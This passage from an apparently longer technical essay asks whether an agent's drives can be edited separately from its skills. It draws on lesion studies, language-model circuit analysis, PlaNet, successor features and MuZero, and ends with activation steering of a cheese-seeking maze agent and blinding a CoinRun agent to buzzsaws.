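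Removing connections between the letters and the hidden layer mainly harmed the network's reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly harmed its reading of concrete words. According to Bullinaria, concrete words have richer meanings and so make more use of clean-up, while abstract words depend more on the direct connections. Neither set of connections specialises in one kind of word, but an investigator who saw only the reading scores might wrongly infer that the network has separate stores for abstract and concrete words.

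Bullinaria sees the remaining disagreement with Plaut as being about whether to call the two damaged places modules. But this account leaves out Plaut's further finding, reported by Malharin and colleagues, that random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit, although one was more common in each. An investigator who treated the letter pathway as one module and the clean-up pathway as another still could not have reliably told from the deficit which was damaged.

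Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network with no hidden layer. Letter units connected to 113 meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections at random. They then measured how far the output was from the correct meaning. When they cut connections from the letters, most of the 100 damaged copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units produced deficits only on concrete words.

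These reversals may be due to chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network that has only one mechanism but shows apparent double dissociations, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. If many damaged copies of a network vary around an average deficit, a few will show the opposite deficit. Researchers who publish the most striking patient cases may be selecting from those tails.

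### The objection from small networks

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that many double dissociations in networks occur only because the networks are small. In a small network, a single unit can matter so much to one item that it acts as a module. In their simulations, as the networks became larger and spread their processing more widely, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, in which items that followed a common rule survived damage better than exceptions.

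Bullinaria checks for this problem by comparing each contribution a unit receives with the unit's total. No single contribution should be large relative to that total. Suppose an output unit needs a total above 2.2 to count as on, and it receives 5. Losing a connection that supplies 4 of the 5 causes an error, but if a hundred connections supply 0.05 each, losing one leaves 4.95 and the unit stays on. Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units trained on the same task. In the smaller network, many single contributions were much larger than the total (other contributions had the opposite sign), while in the larger one very few exceeded it. Avoiding the problem may take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed to learn the task.

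By this standard, the ten-unit hidden layers in Plaut's network are a reason for caution about the reversals. The same concern applies to the network of Malharin and colleagues. Its words have three or four letters, so each meaning unit probably receives only three or four active signals from the letters, and losing one could matter a lot. Each meaning unit receives more signals from other meaning units, and damage to those connections gave less variable results and no reversals. The objection applies less to the main contrast between Plaut's two lesion sites, because the words differ in how they use clean-up, and this explains the contrast.

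Size does not explain every case, however. Bullinaria later found that damage spread over a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common exceptions and rare rule-following items. Frequent practice protects the exceptions, while the rule-following items benefit from their agreement with other items. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, describes the step from a double dissociation to separate modules as an inference to the best explanation. These networks show that other explanations are possible, so the inference has to be judged case by case.

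### Circuits in language models

Language models are far larger than these networks, so a few dominant units are a less likely source of error. Researchers look for circuits in these models, subsets of a network's parts that they claim carry out a particular computation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether such circuits are specific to their tasks, using five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and two sets of exam-style questions.

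For each task, they estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the answer in each of 1,000 examples. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10 per cent in at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. If circuits are specific, removing a task's own circuit should reduce its accuracy more than removing another task's circuit. This extends the crossed comparison of a double dissociation to six tasks.

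They did this with parts of two sizes. The larger parts were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position. The smaller parts were individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. Each cell below gives results from two methods of estimating contributions.

| Parts | Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
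|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% or 78.4% | 0.7 or 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% or 4.5% | 29.4 or 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were therefore stable but barely specific. For most tasks, removing such a circuit did more harm than removing a random set of similar parts. That result alone might have suggested that the circuit was specific to the task, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. In one model, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. The choice of method also mattered, as the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped less than those that one method found for different tasks.

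These tasks are skills rather than drives, and Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to edits that change directions in the activations. Lesions still need careful interpretation, because the large parts lacked specificity. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing it may destroy a general ability that every task needs. If removing it also stopped an agent from pursuing something, the experimenter could easily mistake the block for the drive.

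### Lesions and drives

Suppose one lesion stops the maze mouse from going to the cheese but not to the corner, and another does the opposite. Going to the cheese may depend more on detecting colour, and going to the corner more on detecting the edges of the maze. The lesions may then have damaged these two skills and left both drives intact, much as Plaut's lesions damaged two stages that all words used to different degrees. Tests of recognition and navigation are needed to rule out damaged skills before concluding that the network has a cheese drive in one place and a corner drive in another.

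Removing the drive does not require showing that it is a module, because an edit can separate a drive from the skills even if the drive has no location of its own. Plaut's argument is about whether selective damage shows that a network has separate parts, so it does not count against a lesion that stops the pursuit and spares the skills. A greater risk is that a lesion looks selective only by chance. Among a hundred random lesions, a few may look selective on the mazes used to choose them, so the chosen lesion must also work on new mazes and do better than random lesions of the same size.

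If no lesion is this selective, the pursuit and the skills may be inseparable, or the experimenter may have removed parts that were too large. The contrast between blocks and neurons in Li and Subramani's models suggests that the size of the removed parts can matter.

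## Agents built with a separate reward term

Some agents have a separate drive because their designers gave them one, so it is clear which part to delete. Deleting the part labelled "reward" shows how much of the drive disappears with it when the architecture favours the component account.

### PlaNet's replaceable reward model

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example, PlaNet, which was trained to control simulated bodies from camera images. An encoder compresses what the agent has seen and done into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward from a latent state. Another network learns to turn latent states back into images. Training it encourages the latent states to retain what the camera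 shows, but the agent does not use this network for planning.

At every step, PlaNet's planner draws 1,000 random sequences of 12 actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the 100 sequences with the highest totals, draws 1,000 more that resemble them and repeats the process for ten rounds. The agent then takes the first action of the resulting average sequence and plans again. PlaNet has no policy network, so it has no learned habits of action that could remain if its reward model were removed.

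Replacing the output of PlaNet's reward model with zero gives every action sequence the same score, so the planner keeps an arbitrary 100. Because the search starts from sequences centred on zero, it usually ends with a small random action, and a body that used to walk only twitches. The encoder and transition model are unchanged, which an experimenter can check by decoding their predictions into images. The reward model has its own weights, so PlaNet's drive can be located separately from its skills as well as edited separately. Someone could also train a new reward model on the same latent states to reward lying down, and the same planner would then search for ways to lie down.

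The old reward still affects the model that the new drive uses. Hafner and colleagues trained all the parts together, so errors in predicting reward also shaped the latent state. The agent also collected its own training data by planning for reward. When they collected data with random actions instead, performance fell on all six tasks, and on three of them, including walking, the agent needed the planned data to succeed. A body that moves at random probably spends little time upright, so a model trained on its experience learns little about walking. By the same reasoning, a model trained on a walker's experience may be bad at predicting what happens in a handstand.

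The reward model may also do some of the recognising. In one task, an arm earns reward only when its hand overlaps a target. The latent state may store only the two positions, from which the reward model, with two layers of 200 units, can compute whether they overlap. In that case, deleting the reward model would also delete the overlap detector, as the constitutive account predicts, although a new reward model could relearn to detect overlap from the positions.

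Hafner and colleagues also trained one agent on all six tasks without telling it which task it faced. It learned more slowly but solved them all. Its reward model is separate from the planner but contains all six drives, so zeroing it would remove them all. To remove only the drive to walk, an experimenter would have to change the reward model's output for latent states that represent the walker, without changing its other outputs.

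### Keeping the model and changing the reward

More recent work tries to reduce the influence of the old reward. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) trains world models on data that agents collect for intrinsic rewards, such as curiosity, rather than for a task. In one set of tests, the researchers kept the world model and stored experience but trained a new reward predictor and policy from scratch. This resembles replacing PlaNet's reward model, except that the agent had never pursued a task reward.

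Curiosity gave the best models for tasks the agent had not practised. When agents received measurements such as joint positions rather than images, these models worked as well or nearly as well as those of agents trained on the task itself. With images, the result held for a simulated walker. The researchers consider Craftax, a survival game, harder for this approach because the model has to retain information about earlier events and represent a complicated relation between situations and rewards. These models are still shaped by a past drive, since curiosity is itself a drive, but curiosity leads the agent to a wider range of situations than walking does.

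In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) argue that neural world models usually learn latent states tied to the training task. In their design, part of the latent state consists of explicit symbols, and the reward predictor reads only those. The agent can then adapt to a new reward without further experience, provided that the reward is a function of the same symbols. If a maze agent had symbols only for the positions of the mouse and the cheese, it could adapt to a reward for staying away from the cheese, but not to one for finding a lamp.

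### Successor features

An agent can also change its reward without searching through future actions. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes model-based agents, which adapt to a new reward by searching while they act, from zero-shot methods, which have to adapt without explicit planning. Successor features make this possible by storing predictions about the future in a form that does not mention reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start by writing the reward for a step as

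r = φ · w

Here φ lists features of the step, such as how much cheese and water the agent gets, and w lists what each feature is worth. The dot means to multiply matching entries and add the results. Barreto and colleagues compare w to an animal's changing tastes, since water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less. Since the same w applies at every step, it can be taken outside the sum:

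Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The entries of ψ are the successor features. They predict how much cheese and how much water the agent will collect, with the same discounting, if it takes action a and then follows a particular policy.

Suppose a mouse at a junction has ψ(left) = (0.9, 0.1) and ψ(right) = (0.2, 0.8), where the first number is the prediction for cheese and the second is the prediction for water. Changing w can change which way the mouse goes, even though the predictions stay the same.

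| w | Q(left) | Q(right) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), only cheese matters | 0.9 | 0.2 | Left |
| (0, 1), only water matters | 0.1 | 0.8 | Right |
| (0, 0), neither matters | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| (1, 1), both matter equally | 1 | 1 | Tie |

Setting w to zero removes both drives, however inaccurate ψ is, because zero times any prediction is zero. The predictions remain, so the mouse still has information about where cheese and water are, and setting w back to (1, 0) restores the drive for cheese at once. A tie at one junction would be poor evidence of deletion, because a mouse that values cheese and water equally also has no preference there (last row). At a junction where one path offers more of both, that mouse would choose the better path, while the mouse without drives would still have no preference.

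The features limit which drives w can express. If φ had a single entry for cheese and water together, no choice of w could remove the drive for cheese and keep the one for water.

### How an old drive survives in the predictions

The successor features also depend on the policy the mouse will follow after its next action. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the current policy and the environment's dynamics together determine the agent's trajectories. If an earlier w shaped that policy, the successor features predict what would happen to a mouse that still had the earlier drive.

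In the same maze, a mouse trained only for cheese might turn back for the cheese whenever it stepped right, so it would never reach the water on that side. Its predictions could be ψ(left) = (0.9, 0.1) and ψ(right) = (0.8, 0). If an experimenter changes w to (0, 1), so that only water matters, left scores 0.1 and right scores 0. The mouse goes left, towards the cheese, although there is far more water to the right.

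Deletion still works in this mouse, because w = (0, 0) makes every score zero. But retargeting fails at the junction, because the predictions are based on the assumption that the mouse will keep seeking cheese. An experimenter who used retargeting to test which skills had survived might wrongly conclude that deleting the cheese drive had damaged the mouse's ability to navigate.

Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing successor features for several policies, each learned on a different task. For a new w, the agent scores each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score. If the mouse keeps both the cheese-trained predictions and those in the table, its best score for water is now 0.8 for going right and 0.1 for going left, so it goes right. When the stored predictions are exact, this rule does at least as well as every stored policy.

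They also prove a limit on how much worse the agent can do than the best policy for the new task:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φ_max · d + ε)

In this bound, d is the distance from the new w to the nearest w for which the agent has learned a policy, φ_max is the maximum length of φ, and ε is the error in the predictions. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and no error, a new w at a distance of 0.05 gives a loss of at most 1. The distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is about 1.41, which gives a bound of about 28. Total reward in either task always lies between −10 and 10, so the loss can never exceed 20 and a bound of 28 adds no information. An agent might still do well when given a drive far from its old ones, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

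In one experiment, an agent that used successor features moved through four rooms and collected objects. The objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps, and each change set a new task, for 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than double that of an agent that reused old policies without successor features. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also improved on eight others, although the researchers had already included the distance to each of the 12 targets among its features. These results suggest that an agent can be retargeted when it has varied past experience and suitable features.

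### MuZero's drive has several places

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, an agent that plans without being given the rules of a game. MuZero also has a world model and a reward output, but its model has a narrower purpose, which is to predict rewards, values and policies. One function turns observations into a hidden state, and another predicts the next hidden state and reward after a hypothetical action. A third estimates the value of each hidden state and outputs a policy. Training corrects only the predicted rewards, values and policies, over five hypothetical steps. This training does not require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen or board.

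Deleting the reward output would leave much of the drive in place, because the value estimates still favour situations that used to lead to reward. Even deleting both may not be enough. To choose which action to explore next, MuZero's search takes the one with the highest

Q(z, a) + c · π(a | z) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where z is the hidden state, π is the suggested policy, N(a) is how often the search has tried a, and c sets the weight of the suggestion. If the predicted rewards and values are all zero, so is Q, and the suggested policy controls the search.

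If a mouse with this design has a policy that gives 0.8 to the move towards cheese and 0.2 to the only other move, a search of 50 simulations would try the first move about 40 times and the second about 10. If the mouse then picks a move in proportion to those counts, it still goes towards the cheese about four times in five. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the policy network played Atari games well on its own, and suggested that it had learned the benefits of search during training. The edit therefore has to include the policy. Making the policy uniform as well would remove the remaining preference, but the skills left over would still depend on a hidden state trained to predict what was rewarded.

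### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theory of what such a model can leave out. Planning often relies on a Bellman update, which estimates the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the next state:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ · v(s′)]

The average is over the actions that policy π takes and the states s′ that follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same updates for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. Within those sets, a planner gets the same results from either model, even if the models' predictions about the world differ.

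For example, a corridor might lead to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, with both rooms worth 5 because they contain the same cheese. A model that always predicts the red room gives the same value update as the true model. If a new value function assigns 1 to the red room and 0 to the blue one, the average next value is 0.5 under the true model but 1 under the simpler one. The simpler model is therefore good enough for seeking cheese, but not for a new drive that values the two rooms differently.

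Adding policies or value functions leaves fewer models that fit. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities contain 1,900 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues prove a bound under which matching ten independent value functions under five suitable policies may leave up to 1,000 degrees of freedom, while matching twenty leaves none. Learning an accurate model is therefore more useful for an agent rewarded for many things than for one rewarded only for cheese.

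Value-equivalent models can ignore parts of the environment unrelated to the task, which *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes as a benefit. In Grimm and colleagues' experiments, these models produced better policies than models trained to predict the next state accurately, especially when the models had little capacity. But someone who wants to delete a drive and reuse the model for a different one may need the parts of the environment it ignored.

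### What MuZero learned in practice

The principle describes what a perfectly trained model could omit, but MuZero's training may fall short of that. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned.

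The models were accurate over very short sequences, but their errors grew as the sequences approached the training length, even when the models predicted the results of the agent's own behaviour. That length was ten steps for the pole and the spacecraft and five for Breakout. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions for the pole and four for the other tasks. Errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. A drive for something new would often require such sequences.

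They also tested whether the model could support planning without the agent's learned preferences. They replaced the suggested policy with one that gave every action the same probability, and replaced the value estimates with random simulated continuations. Planning then worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the suggested policy, planning did better than that policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout. The suggested policy helped partly because it steered the search toward actions whose results the model predicted more accurately.

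This experiment removes the stored habits and keeps the old reward predictor, so it tests whether the model is useful without them. The model was not useful in two of the three tasks, even for the goal the agent had trained on. He and colleagues did not try a new reward, and they warn against applying their results to related agents with additional training objectives. They suggest that a model trained to reconstruct observations, as PlaNet's was, might generalise better when data are scarce.

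### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at many goals must have an accurate world model, though a narrowly trained agent can do without one. The proof applies to agents that receive a goal as an input. It assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

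They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. In a hypothetical example, a lever releases food with an unknown probability. With its first action, the agent must choose whether to try to get food at most k times in 100 pulls or more than k times. A competent agent chooses the more likely outcome. If it switches from one goal to the other at about k = 70, the lever probably works about 70 per cent of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between planners and rewards is not a problem here, because the experimenter sets both goals.

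Repeating this for every transition gives an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when the agent can handle 101 subgoals in sequence, and about 0.024 when it can handle 1,001. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to policies that choose at random.

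The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can obtain a useful bound on the transition probabilities from the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one. The theorem also does not cover the cheese-seeking mouse, however far ahead it plans, because the proof's procedure needs an agent's responses to many different goals. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that agents can learn to plan without a designed model, so the mouse's network may still contain a world model, but competence at one goal does not guarantee that it does.

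The theorem guarantees that the policy of an agent with many goals encodes information about the world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan or stores it separately from its drives. The theorem also assumes that the goal is a separate input, which is how the component account describes a drive. An enormous lookup table with a separate list of actions for each goal would satisfy the theorem. Erasing one list would stop the agent from pursuing that goal without affecting the others, but the table would contain no planner that a new goal could use.

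## A maze agent that seeks cheese

The mouse's network takes a picture of the maze and outputs a move. Unlike PlaNet, whose designers built a part labelled "reward", it has no part designed to hold a goal. In 2023 Mini and colleagues looked inside this network and found activations that track where the cheese is. By editing activations, they could make the mouse ignore the cheese or walk to places where there was none. To their knowledge, they were the first to pinpoint the representation of a goal inside a trained policy network. It is less clear whether they found the mouse's drive or only its ability to see cheese.

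### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze agents that differed only in where the cheese could appear. For one agent it was always in the top-right square, for the next somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares, and so on up to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5 × 5 agent, which had trained on 100,000 mazes. Its network has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture, which shows the whole maze.

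The mouse learned to head for the corner, even though going there did not guarantee the reward. The cheese could be in any open square of the 5 × 5 region.

After training, the cheese can be anywhere. If it lies on the way to the corner, you can't tell from the mouse's path whether the mouse is heading for the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues therefore used only mazes with a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. They also excluded mazes with cheese in the 5 × 5 region, which left 5,239 of the original 10,000.

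The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which weighs several features to predict a yes-or-no outcome, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The larger each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

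The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Accuracy fell to 75.9 per cent without it, but was near 82 per cent when either of the other variables was dropped instead. The mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese in one maze, but won't make a two-square detour in another where the cheese is farther from the corner. Shard theory would predict this, since the cheese was always near the corner when the mouse earned its rewards.

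The effect of straight-line distance is more surprising, because the mouse cannot walk through walls and an efficient planner would count only steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close. The evidence is weaker here, because straight-line distance and step count from the decision square are highly correlated (0.886). When they ran the same regression on 13 of the agents, the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in a fourth.

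The mouse may also have more than two drives. In some mazes it settles in a dead end well below the corner instead of going to the cheese or the corner. Mini and colleagues at first treated these mazes as exceptions but later decided that the mouse's goals were richer than "cheese" and "corner".

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a channel. About halfway through the mouse's network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 values, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues compared these activations across mazes with cheese in different places. In channel 55, the values were positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. They identified ten more cheese-following channels by eye.

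A channel can track the cheese's location without affecting what the mouse does. To test for an effect, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the 11 channels into a run on the first maze, and let the later layers run as usual. If the later layers use these channels only for the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were at its location in the second maze.

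Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most probable move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in different places, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The first figure is expected to be below 100 per cent, because both cheese positions may lie in the same direction, or the mouse may be going to the corner anyway. The second is harder to explain if the channels carry only the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also affect behaviour weakly in other ways.

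They also compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere. But even when the cheese was in the same place, replacing them changed the mouse's behaviour more than replacing random channels did. Turner, who supervised the project, thought these results were a bit weaker than they should have been if the hypothesis were right. The team may have picked channels that have large effects in general, and an average over all squares can hide a big change at one junction.

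In a blog post about the same work, Mini and colleagues describe an ablation by Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers. He set channel 55 to zero and looked at the mouse's moves in dozens of mazes. The mouse's pursuit of cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he noticed no other change. This is some evidence that an edit can reduce the pursuit and spare navigation, but poor evidence that the two can be separated by location, because most of the pursuit remained without the channel.

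### Moving the target with one activation

If the later layers take the mouse's target from channel 55, a large value elsewhere in the channel should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation to 5.5, while real cheese normally produces a value of about 0.6. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Replacing all the other values in the channel with −0.2 worked about as well, so the exact negative values do not seem to matter much.

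To measure how well this works, they took the cheese out of the maze and computed a score for each square:

score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to the square, and each p is the probability that the mouse makes the right move at that step. The score is an average probability per step, so a path's length doesn't by itself lower it. The score averaged 0.647 over all the open squares in 13 × 13 mazes when they edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

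These scores are not success rates. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk the whole path without a wrong move or a pause only about 1.3 per cent of the time. At 0.695, the figure would be about 2.6 per cent. The mouse will arrive more often than this because it can correct a wrong move. In a comment on the blog post, a team member estimated off the cuff that retargeting would succeed about 50 per cent of the time for the top left of a maze and 14 per cent for the bottom right.

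Retargeting worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner. At every distance, though, the mouse was more likely to reach the target square with the edit than without it. The drive towards the corner probably remains active and competes with the new target.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking circuits that they did not find. The edits may also have been poor imitations of cheese. The later layers did not receive one very large value in an otherwise unchanged grid during training, so they might respond to it less than to real cheese even if the network had no other cheese-seeking circuits.

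Retargeting is nevertheless good evidence for part of the component account. The mouse can find its way around walls to a place an experimenter chooses, so its route-finding does not depend on cheese being there. The mouse trained on only one goal, but the cheese appeared in many squares, so the mouse had to learn to use the cheese's position. The same mechanism works to some extent for positions outside the training region.

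The edit separates the target's position from the skill of reaching it. It doesn't delete a drive, because the edited mouse still pursues something.

### The cheese vector

The team's method for suppressing the pursuit was steering. Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese present and once without it. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector:

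cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every step the mouse took. At the starting square, if a is the activations with cheese and b the activations without it, the result is trivially a − (a − b) = b, so the rest of the network receives exactly what it would in a maze with no cheese. Once the mouse moves, the subtraction may not exactly cancel the effect of the cheese.

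The cheese vector lowered the median probability of taking the path to the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. The probability of taking the path to the corner rose, and the probability of doing anything else barely changed. The edited mouse still finds its way to the top right, but adding random numbers of similar size instead made its moves incoherent. The cheese vector therefore does not work simply by disrupting the network.

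Adding the cheese vector had no noticeable effect. The team first hypothesized that the vector represented a general motivation to seek cheese, so adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more. The mouse already took the path to the cheese with high probability in many mazes, which might explain part of the null result. But adding the vector also had no noticeable effect in the other mazes, where there was room for an increase.

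Turner tried the same subtraction on the other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every agent that sometimes went out of its way for cheese, although the 2 × 2 agent did so too rarely to give a clear result. The agent trained with the cheese always in the corner square ignored cheese even before the subtraction.

In the 14 × 14 agent, subtracting the vector made the mouse weakly avoid the cheese instead of seeking it. Turner suggested a smaller multiple of the vector might work better there.

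### Ignoring cheese or failing to see it

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one place in the maze. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing. The network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal gives it no new information.

Mini and colleagues tested this by moving vectors between mazes. A vector computed in one maze also worked in a maze with different walls if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Otherwise, it usually had no effect. This is strong evidence that the vector doesn't represent a general motivation, because a vector that represented how much the mouse wants cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Presumably the edited mouse would still go to a second piece of cheese on the other side of the maze.

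Mini and colleagues also compared a mouse in a maze without cheese to a mouse in the same maze with cheese but with the vector subtracted. In the examples they show, the two mice behaved the same way in mazes 0 and 12 but differently in maze 7. They say that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does but not a full account of it. They give no figure for how often the approximation holds, so the claim that it "often" does rests on inspecting individual mazes.

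The exceptions may arise because the mouse is close to the cheese. Each activation halfway through the network depends on a limited region of the picture. The position of a distant mouse should therefore have little effect on the activations around the cheese, so the subtraction removes almost exactly what the cheese added. But if the mouse is close enough to affect those activations too, the subtraction can be less exact. Maze 7 has only 5 × 5 squares, so the mouse is never far from the cheese.

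A reader of the blog post similarly argued that subtracting the equivalent vector from the pixels would erase the cheese from the picture, and that the same should be true in any layer that is still mostly decoding the picture. The reader therefore expected the subtraction to work almost anywhere in the network. If it stopped working at some layer, the reader said, the agent must have started planning its moves by that layer. An experimenter who wanted to remove the drive but keep the recognition would have to edit the network after that point.

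The cheese vector therefore supports separability by edit in a limited sense. An edit can stop the mouse from pursuing a particular piece of cheese and leave its navigation intact, but it probably does this by removing a skill, the ability to recognize cheese at that place.

Turner found a second vector that at first looks more like a drive. He computed it by subtracting the activations for a maze from the activations for the same maze with a path opened to the extreme top-right square. Adding this vector attracts the mouse to the top-right corner, often in other mazes too. If the cheese vector is also subtracted, the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner.

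Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But subtracting the vector does not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, and Turner did not know why. The vector might instead make the network register an open path at a particular place. When Turner computed it in a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle of the larger maze. This is roughly where the small maze's top-right corner would have been, because small mazes sit in the middle of the picture with padding around them. Either way, subtracting this vector or the cheese signal does not remove the drive towards the corner, and subtracting the cheese signal makes the mouse follow that drive more often.

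### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In an earlier study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to make an agent blind and measured how well this worked. They trained the agent to play CoinRun, in which it has to dodge enemies and stationary buzzsaws on the way to the coin. Its network outputs a policy and a value, which here estimates the chance of completing the level, with a small discount for time.

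The researchers looked at the third of the network's five convolutional layers and asked which activations raised or lowered the value. They found combinations of channels that responded to particular objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Each combination is a direction v in the space of activations. To blind the agent to an object, they changed the next layer's weights so that they ignore that direction, which has the same effect as replacing the activations a at each position with

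a − (a · v / |v|²) v

Suppose there are two channels and v = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (14, 2) are the sum of (6, 8), which points along v, and (8, −6), which is at right angles to it. The edited weights respond only to (8, −6). In the real network, each v pointed almost entirely along a single channel, so the edit was nearly the same as setting that channel's outgoing weights to zero. Unlike the cheese vector, the edit is permanent and works wherever the object appears.

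Hilton and colleagues then tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
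| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit was selective. Failures caused by buzzsaws became about 34 times as common, but failures from other causes did not rise, and the agent still completed about 87 per cent of levels. Editing out the agent's detection of enemies moving left also increased collisions with enemies moving right, from 0.12 to 0.97 per cent. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction, which may account for this. They report no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities.

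The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed because of them in 32.20 per cent of levels. The edit produced about 39 per cent of that increase in failures. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50 per cent before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. This makes it more plausible that Mini and colleagues also missed some circuits in the maze network, since both networks seem to store the same information more than once.

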